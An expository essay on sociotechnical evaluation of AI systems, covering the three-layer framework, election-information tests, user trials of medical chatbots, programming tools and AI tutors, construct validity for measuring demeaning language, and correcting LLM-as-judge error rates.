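# Sociotechnical evaluation of deployed AI systems, and what it borrows from safety-critical fields

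## What is a sociotechnical evaluation of an AI system?

A sociotechnical evaluation of an AI system covers the people and institutions around the system as well as its technical parts. Developers usually test AI by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right, which measures how the software performs. A hospital may also want to know whether its nurses will notice the software's mistakes, and an election office may want to know whether voters will turn up on the right day. Answering these questions requires collecting information about the nurses and voters.

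An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any product or use. An AI system is the model plus the other parts of the product: the interface, the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, the filters that block some outputs, and connected tools such as web search. The deployment context is the system's users and their tasks, along with the organisation, rules and surroundings in which they use it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "AI system" more narrowly, for a trained model plus any filters, before anyone builds it into a product. The broader sense is more useful for evaluation, because a company can change how its chatbot behaves without altering the model.

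Evaluators can use several methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets them compare models. In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. In a field test, ordinary users do realistic tasks with the system. A randomised trial randomly assigns people or groups to use the system or not, and compares their outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues point out that, whatever the method, someone must then judge the result against a standard that measurement does not provide, such as "fair" or "safe enough".

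### Origin of the term

The word "socio-technical" comes from studies of British coal mines by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research and consulting body. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the practice of treating each production unit as a socio-technical system to the institute's first mining study, published in 1951. The government had recently nationalised the industry, and the mines were mechanising. Eric Trist, one of the institute's founders, recalled that productivity had failed to keep pace with mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20%, and labour disputes were frequent even though employment conditions had improved (quoted on the blog Eight to Late).

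Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, explain what had gone wrong. Miners had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own small tunnel and paid by the weight of coal it dug. With payment by weight, a team could see at once how it was doing, and had something to be proud of and compete over. The new machinery needed many men at once. Managers began to measure output in aggregate, the men lost their skilled roles in their teams, and the resulting slowdowns erased the gains the machines should have brought. An engineer who tested the machinery by itself might have found nothing wrong with it. The Tavistock researchers concluded that the mine could restore efficiency only by treating the machines and the miners' social structure as one unit.

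They later studied the organisation of labour as something that could be altered, as an engineer alters a machine, and compared different ways of arranging the work. In what they called composite teams, every member had several skills, could swap shifts with the others and took an equal share of a common pay note.

The term has since spread to management research, computing and AI policy, and its meaning has become less clear. Chen and Metcalf complain that official documents often leave it undefined, and that some technologists arguably use it to dismiss social difficulties as outside an engineer's responsibilities. They argue for a narrower meaning, in which the term refers to an empirical method for observing how a technology operates in its surroundings. This method complements but does not replace technical analysis. In their view, the developer's responsibility continues after release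 because that is when the system first affects people outside the laboratory.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

Weidinger and colleagues turn this outlook into a framework of three layers, which they distinguish by what the evaluator examines.

At the *capability* layer, the evaluator examines the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. They might count factual errors or check whether quality drops when the prompt is in another language.

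At the *human interaction* layer, the evaluator studies people using the system to find out which users it works for and whether people come to rely on it when they should not. Some of these effects take time to develop, so they may not show up in a single session.

The *systemic impact* layer covers the larger structure the system has entered, such as a labour market, a country's news media or a single clinic. Some harms are visible only at this scale. For example, a writing assistant could make a million people's prose slightly more similar without any single conversation looking odd.

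Evaluators reach the upper two layers much less often than the first. These layers exist because the same capability can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another. Weidinger and colleagues take this idea from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how the parts of a system interact as well as how each part fails. Evaluators can work on all the layers at once rather than in sequence. The layers also overlap. When a red teamer records how hard it was to extract dangerous instructions, the record is evidence about both the system and the difficulty a malicious user would face. The layers can also influence one another. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data can affect a model's behaviour.

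Evidence about systemic impact tends to come late. Direct effects may remain unknown until after release, and a small pilot can mislead because an effect that appears among a few users may vanish once everyone has the system. Forecasts and studies of comparable older technologies provide some evidence earlier, but it is quite uncertain.

In *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) instead divide evaluation into two categories. The first covers what a tester can examine in a base system, meaning one with no predetermined application, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The second covers what a tester can examine only in society, such as effects on labour or the concentration of authority. They hold that tests without context give narrow insights but can still catch patterns that would be inadmissible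 in any context. That seems right, because a tester can tell that a model reproducing people's private data is a problem without running a user study.

In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes the more radical argument that models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values, and that a benchmark helps to shape what a model appears to be. If so, even the capability layer is less self-contained than it looks. The three layers are still a convenient way to sort evidence, and they were never claimed to have sharp boundaries.

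### Misinformation at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues work through misinformation, meaning false or misleading information that people often spread without intending to, as their main example.

At the capability layer, evaluators usually measure how often a system's outputs are false. They check statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or have human raters determine what share of the statements can be traced to a source. The TruthfulQA benchmark measures how often a model gives false answers that it learned by imitating human writing. These methods have known weaknesses. Raters may trace a statement to a source that is itself unreliable. Debated political questions may have no agreed answer to check against, and reference answers on developing subjects such as Covid-19 go out of date.

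Accuracy is also a poor measure of how likely an output is to mislead people. A synthetic video of a cat scuba diving is false but will fool almost nobody, while a plausible but wrong election date could fool many. Evaluators can try to score how realistic an output looks, but critics have found that automated realism scores correlate poorly with how people perceive quality.

At the human interaction layer, researchers test whether people believe an AI system's output. They ask participants to tell synthetic items from human-made ones, or measure whether reading AI-generated text changes participants' views. Prior beliefs, trust in the source and repeated exposure all affect what a person accepts. Safeguards also need testing at this layer, because labelling some items as fake may lead readers to conclude that the unlabelled ones are true. Researchers established this "implied truth effect"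 before generative AI was in wide use, and Weidinger and colleagues want it tested again. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes another study at this layer, which tested how looking up politics with AI affected people's knowledge of key issues.

Evaluators have to study whole populations to learn how far false content spreads and what effect it has. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study that estimated the prevalence of fake news from nationally representative samples of Americans' television, desktop and mobile use, and they suggest doing the same for synthetic content. Surveys can track public trust in the media over time. Another group compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system, to see whether people were contributing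 less to shared knowledge.

An incident in May 2023 involved every layer. An AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market dipped briefly. How realistic the image looked is a question about capability. But whether journalists believed it and the market moved on their reports depended on how newsrooms check pictures and how quickly traders react to headlines, which no test of the image generator would have covered.

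### Verification and validation

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation, a distinction that applies across the layers. Verification is checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation is checking whether it does what its users need. A system can pass verification but fail validation because the people who write a specification may leave out something that matters, as the mine's planners left out the teams.

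Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's Claude models searched the web when asked about the US midterm elections. Across more than 600 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. This is verification, because Anthropic checked that the models did what it wanted them to do. But a voter needs the correct polling place, which a search may or may not find.

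Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, from early 2024, reports a similar check by outsiders. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT would direct certain questions about voting procedure to the website CanIVote.org. Journalists put six questions to the free version, and it never directed them there, though OpenAI had not said when the policy would start. Google had promised to restrict election answers, and its Gemini chatbot consistently told users to run a Google search instead, so it met its specification. Validation would mean finding out whether that response helped a person who had just asked where to vote, which six questions typed by journalists cannot establish.

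### Model and system in tests of voting information

Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and three from Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October, they had analysed 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

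In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could lead a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

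The difference between 13.9% and 5.9% reflects a judgement about what a voter might do with a wrong answer. No voters took part, so the test belongs to the capability layer even though its questions came from real searches.

A test of a chatbot's answers about voting also measures different things depending on how the testers reach the chatbot. Programmers can use a developer interface to send text to a model from their own software. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds standing instructions that call for political neutrality in every conversation, and a question about registration or polling places brings up a banner that points to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter resource. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced a live connection between ChatGPT and the registration rules, deadlines and voting locations that the organisation Democracy Works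 compiles with election officials. These additions are part of the system, so a tester who bypasses them is measuring something closer to the model.

Some of these additions could help voters without improving a chatbot's score. Anyone who scores only the text will mark a wrong answer the same way with or without a banner beside it, but a voter might click the banner and find the right date. Only a test with voters could show how often that happens.

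The choice of interface led to a dispute in 2024. In their first investigation, Proof News and a research lab had experts, including state and local election officials, rate more than 130 answers obtained through developer interfaces. According to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading and could keep voters*, a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what a person typically experiences with a chatbot. When the journalists repeated some questions on the consumer chatbots, several answers improved. For example, GPT-4 had said through the developer interface that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, but the ChatGPT chatbot correctly indicated that Texas bars clothing promoting a candidate within 100 feet of a polling place.

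This comparison is weaker than it looks because the journalists changed the model as well as the interface. The first round used GPT-4, and the second, some weeks later, used ChatGPT 3.5. "Meaningless" also goes too far, because other companies build products on developer interfaces, and users of those products get only the safeguards those companies choose to add.

The deployment context can vary even when the whole system is held fixed. States United's *AI and Elections* collected answers to voters' questions in January and February 2026 from the free version of ChatGPT and from Google's AI. It used Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. In every condition tested, the platforms were inconsistent in where they sent voters for information.

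## How well do benchmark results predict what happens when people use a system?

A high benchmark score does not reliably mean that people will do well with a system. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers tested AI models alone and also had members of the public do the same task with the models' help. Trials in programming and education are weaker evidence about benchmarks because most measured only how people did, but they show how much results can vary with who uses a system and how.

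### Chatbots and medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment, which was run from Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

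The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also tested each model without participants, by giving it the full text of the scenarios and asking it the same two questions.

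| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it named one in a little under half of its answers. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with roughly 43% of all answers right, compared with the 20% expected from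 guessing.

The table shows that models almost always named a relevant condition when they read the whole scenario, but only about two-thirds of the time when they had to learn about the case from a participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

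Many participants failed to use the correct suggestions they received. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants were not much better than chance at picking from the suggestions.

The gap in naming conditions may look larger than it is, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours anyone who names many conditions. Choosing a course of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. The gap there was much smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

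The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 for imagining that they were, and a person with real symptoms might try harder or panic. The researchers also used the models through developer interfaces rather than the consumer products.

### Benchmark questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for humans.

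With three models and ten scenarios, there were 30 pairs of scores to compare. The benchmark score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for the course of action in 26. The benchmark and participant scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a developer couldn't reliably estimate people's results by discounting the benchmark score. In several cases, a benchmark score above 80% went with a human score below 20%. Noise probably explains some of the lack of correlation, since a few topics had very few questions (six on tinnitus, for example).

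The other cheap test used simulated users, which are AI models that play the part of a person. In each of 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, was given a scenario, and consulted one of the three chatbots before answering. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than real people did.

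The simulated patients also varied far less than real people. Each pairing of a scenario with a chatbot had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 pairings all ten were right or all ten were wrong about what to do. When the simulated score for knowing what to do was ten points higher in one scenario than in another, the human score was only about two or three points higher. The simulated and human scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

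This simulation used only one model and one set of instructions. Simulated patients who left out symptoms or asked leading questions might behave more like humans, but their designers would need results from real people to know whether they did.

### Felt and measured speed among programmers

Programming tools had also done well in controlled tests. In one laboratory experiment, AI assistance made programmers 56% faster, but their task was to write a very basic web server, and the models' training data probably included a lot of similar code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They did the research at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

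The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone may read and build on. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it contained over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

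The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the study, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

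Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these, the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects, would not apply to someone starting a small program from scratch.

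The study by Becker and colleagues is weaker evidence about prediction than the Oxford study because they did not run a benchmark on the same 246 tasks. They mention preliminary results from autonomous agents, which work without human help, on several of the same projects. The agents could often get the main function working but left out tests or documentation, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether code runs would count many of these attempts as successes, even though a developer would still have to finish the job.

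The sample of sixteen developers is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, and the researchers warn against generalising from this setting. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more for evaluation, because it casts doubt on any study that only asks people whether AI helped.

### METR's later measurements

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval for the change in time −38% to +9%) and the new developers 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither estimate is clear evidence of a speed-up.

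METR does not trust these numbers much. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. The trial was therefore missing the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

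METR has since tried other methods. In one study, it collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code (METR, 2026). An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the true benefit.

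METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value produced were only 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that is quick to make but not very important. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

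METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that a better model can help its users more, at least on this task. Because nobody had to work without AI, the pilot did not measure how much either model helps compared with having none.

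### Two trials of AI tutors

The METR studies involved similar people doing similar work. Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had much less in common, and one found a much larger gain than the other.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. The students came from 12 schools in one district, according to Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026). Teachers were to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total. Mathematics results improved by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

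*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students practised on the learning website Khan Academy during their daily remedial mathematics sessions, with help from its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Their results improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of the students tried the tutor at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

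| Trial | Students | Use of the tutor | Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Junior secondary, Sierra Leone | In lessons, led by teachers | Mathematics | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle school, Tennessee | In remedial practice, when students chose to ask | Mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 |

The most plausible explanation for the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is who decided when to use the tutor. Teachers in Sierra Leone had to make it part of their lessons, while students in Tennessee could ignore it and mostly did. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that a lack of engagement limited the gains. Their tutor was set up to coach students rather than give them answers, so good design evidently does not guarantee large gains.

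The difference may also be smaller than it looks. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, lists only 24 Sierra Leone classrooms with the tutor and 24 without. The reported p-value of 0.029 implies a confidence interval of very roughly 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result.

Results can also depend on whether students are tested with or without AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies with strong causal evidence and found that students do better while they have AI, but results are mixed when they later work without it. Students who let an AI tutor do their thinking might learn less even while their practice scores improve.

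The two trials also differed in country, tutor and length, and the Tennessee students were in remedial sessions, so comparing the results cannot separate the effects of these differences. That would take a trial that changed one thing at a time, for example by giving every school the same tutor and asking only half of the teachers to lead its use. More studies are appearing, but Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an update that counts 52 causal papers, still warns against generalising broadly across American schools.

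A benchmark alone could not have predicted this difference. It can measure how well Khanmigo explains fractions, but the score would be the same whether students wrote to the tutor every day or never.

### The case for benchmarks

Developers still have good reasons to use benchmarks. A benchmark takes effort to build but fairly little to run again. Everyone can use the same questions, so results are easy to compare. A developer can also get results before anyone outside the company has used the system. A trial with people is much slower. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time AI companies had released much newer models.

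Cost is a weaker argument against user studies than it first seems. The Oxford participants cost £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, excluding the researchers' time. Studying professionals at work is more expensive. The developers in METR's first trial worked roughly 490 hours at $150 an hour, or about $74,000. METR expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because the comparison group will take longer and longer to do the same work without AI.

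Benchmarks are also the right tool for some questions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using AI. Benchmarks can measure first-order effects. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, since a chatbot that cannot recognise pneumonia from a full description is unlikely to help someone who describes it badly. But a high score doesn't show whether people will describe their symptoms well enough for the chatbot to recognise the illness.

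Comparing models by their scores has become harder as models have improved. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are so close together that they barely distinguish the models. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

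In the Oxford study, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming relevant conditions when tested alone, but it mentioned them most often when talking to participants. The differences between the models in conversation were within the margin of error, so the order may not have reversed. Still, the models' scores when tested alone would have been a poor basis for choosing one for patients.

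### Will stronger models narrow the gap?

The models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and METR's first trial used tools from early 2025, so the problem may go away as models improve. A better chatbot might ask about symptoms a patient forgot to mention, and a better coding agent might write the missing tests.

Evidence from programming gives this argument some support. METR's returning developers went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speed-up, though the second estimate is unreliable. The pilot with Fable 5 is stronger evidence because METR randomly assigned the models and the newer one clearly helped more. A coding agent can also do much of a task alone, so there are fewer points where a person can lose the benefit.

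A model that leads a benchmark ranking may still be unable to do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. Gains on individual tasks also do not always lead to equal gains in finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released did not rise as much.

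More medical knowledge would not help much, because Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when it had the full scenario. Its users needed a chatbot that could interview them and make its best suggestion hard to miss. Newer models may well be better at this, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores will carry over to real users. Repeating their experiment with current models would be the most direct way to find out.

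The argument is weakest for tutoring. A stronger model cannot help a student who never writes to it, and one that solves every problem instantly could give students less reason to think.

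## How can an abstract concern such as demeaning language be measured?

Evaluators can measure demeaning language by deciding which patterns of wording count as demeaning, counting them, and then checking whether the counts capture what they were meant to measure. The last step is hard because people disagree about what demeans a social group, even within the group. Evaluators therefore have no agreed answers to check against, unlike in the Oxford study of medical chatbots, where doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario.

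Social scientists call an abstract quality of this kind a construct. They have studied constructs such as ideology, democracy and media bias for over fifty years, although nobody can observe them directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is the same sort of problem. They want developers to copy the procedure social scientists use to turn an idea into a number, not to give AI systems tests written for people. The aim is validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

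### From a broad idea to a count

The procedure has four levels, which Wallach and colleagues adapt from a 2001 framework by the political scientists Adcock and Collier.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by the idea | Any social group, and any sense of "demeaning" |
| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | A list of linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups |
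| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | Annotators, their guidelines and a rule for adding up |
| Measurements | The numbers | A count for each output |

The evaluators get from the background concept to the systematised concept by first choosing some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then choosing a definition of demeaning language. One candidate covers text that has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too vague to use for counting demeaning sentences, since two careful readers could disagree about whether a sentence threatens anyone's dignity.

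In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) analyze demeaning language more concretely. Speech act theory separates the words of an utterance from what the speaker does by uttering them and from what happens as a result. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question, makes a request, and may lead to someone passing the salt. They treat demeaning as something a text does, which is to disempower a group by presenting it as different from others.

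Researchers list the patterns that make language demeaning. A text can stigmatise a group, for example with a slur or by calling its members diseased. It can cast them as outsiders, or reduce them to their bodies or to a single flattering trait. It can also dehumanise them by likening them to animals, objects or babies. Asking why a group is "always whining" counts as dehumanising because it likens adults to children.

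The patterns describe the system's behaviour, not its effects on people. Finding out whether readers feel humiliated or stop taking part in public debate requires studying the readers. Counting patterns therefore belongs to the capability layer, even though demeaning language is a social concern.

Each pattern then gets an indicator, which here is a whole number counting how often the pattern occurs in an output. Wallach and colleagues add the indicators up, so an output that likens disabled people to children twice and to a disease once has a total of three. This method is easy to understand, but it gives a slur the same weight as a remark about whining, and some evaluators would want to weight them differently.

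The evaluators build an instrument only at this stage. If people will do the counting, the evaluators must choose them. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to be targeted by them, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to find ambiguities in the guidelines. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, instead used an automated classifier, which would give yes-or-no labels that do not record how often a pattern occurs.

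The evaluators also have to choose which outputs to examine. A random sample of ordinary conversations can show how often a typical user will see demeaning text. Red-teaming outputs can't show that frequency, although they may be more useful for building a filter. A system that nobody has used yet has no conversations to sample. Replaying messages from an older chatbot's users is a poor substitute, because what people type depends on the replies they have just received. Evaluators could simulate users, but the simulated patients in the Oxford study were a poor guide to real ones.

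Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, went almost straight from a high-level definition to collecting data from crowdworkers. The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype. If they disagreed, the score mixes several constructs, and nobody can tell from it which ones.

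### Seven kinds of validity evidence

Once the instrument exists, its users need reasons to trust it. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence, each raising different questions about the example.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | A question about the demeaning-text count |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure looks reasonable | Would a colleague notice that the list of patterns leaves out slurs? |
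| Content | Whether it covers the important parts of the construct and nothing else | Should calling disabled people "inspirational" be on the list? |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same or a similar thing | Do the annotators' counts match those of a classifier trained to find the same patterns? |
| Discriminant | Whether it differs from measures of other things | Is the count low for text that is hostile but demeans no group? |
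| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts outside the definition | Do high counts predict that the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups? |
| Hypothesis | Whether it confirms what people already know about the construct | Do outputs with high counts draw more complaints from users? |
| Consequential | What happens because someone measures this | If a company blocks high-scoring outputs, will disabled people lose help with writing about their own lives? |

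No single kind of evidence is enough. A bad classifier that flags every sentence mentioning disabled people would probably do well on the predictive question, because outputs that mention a group tend to follow prompts that mention it. Evaluators would catch the flaw with the discriminant question if they included neutral sentences about disability. Agreement between two instruments can also mislead, since a classifier trained on the annotators' labels may have learned their mistakes.

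A failed check also doesn't show what caused the failure. If high counts don't correlate with complaints, the list of patterns may be wrong, or the annotators may have applied a good list carelessly. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the check with another instrument that uses the same list. If the second instrument passes, the problem is probably with the first instrument rather than the list.

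They admit that nobody can say exactly how much evidence is sufficient, only that high-stakes uses need more.

### Affected people and subject experts

People outside AI can contribute most when evaluators write the definition and when they check the result. A disabled person, a sociologist or a linguist does not need to read code to object that a list of patterns omits "inspirational". If a classifier is the only record of the definition, hardly anyone except its developers can dispute that definition.

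Wallach and colleagues warn that members of a group may feel excluded if evaluators ask for their views only after settling the definition. The National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) records a workshop at which Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that this is common, and that even projects that involve frontline workers and community members rarely give them a real part in designing the measures.

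Users can change what counts as an error. Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* describes a classifier that finds news articles for Pregnancy Justice, an American legal advocacy group that tracks criminal charges related to pregnancy. About 40% of the articles it returned were irrelevant by the developers' definition, so the developers looked for ways to reduce that share. When they showed the staff that a stricter setting would also miss relevant articles, the staff said they wanted the irrelevant ones because they learned about related policy debates from them. The developers had measured the false positives correctly but had wrongly assumed that all of them were unwanted.

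Evaluators also need to recheck an instrument's validity when it is used in a new context. Suppose they validate the demeaning-text count on a general chatbot, and a company then uses it on a writing assistant for disabled authors. Some of these authors will deliberately use slurs about themselves, and the words will serve a different purpose than they did in the chatbot's text. The instrument would still count every slur, and the company might conclude that its product had become abusive.

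### Correcting an automated judge

Paying people to read every output is expensive, so many evaluators use an AI model as a judge. Its reliability depends on two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of demeaning outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of all other outputs that it correctly leaves alone. Together with the true rate of demeaning text, they determine what the judge will report:

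observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that 1% of outputs are demeaning, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585

Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are demeaning. The judge flags 90 of these and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so it reports a rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%. About 85% of its flags are false alarms, even though it classifies roughly 95% of all outputs correctly. If more than a third of outputs were demeaning, the same judge would understate the rate, because its misses would outnumber its false alarms.

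Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening. It rearranges the formula to solve for the true rate:

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.01

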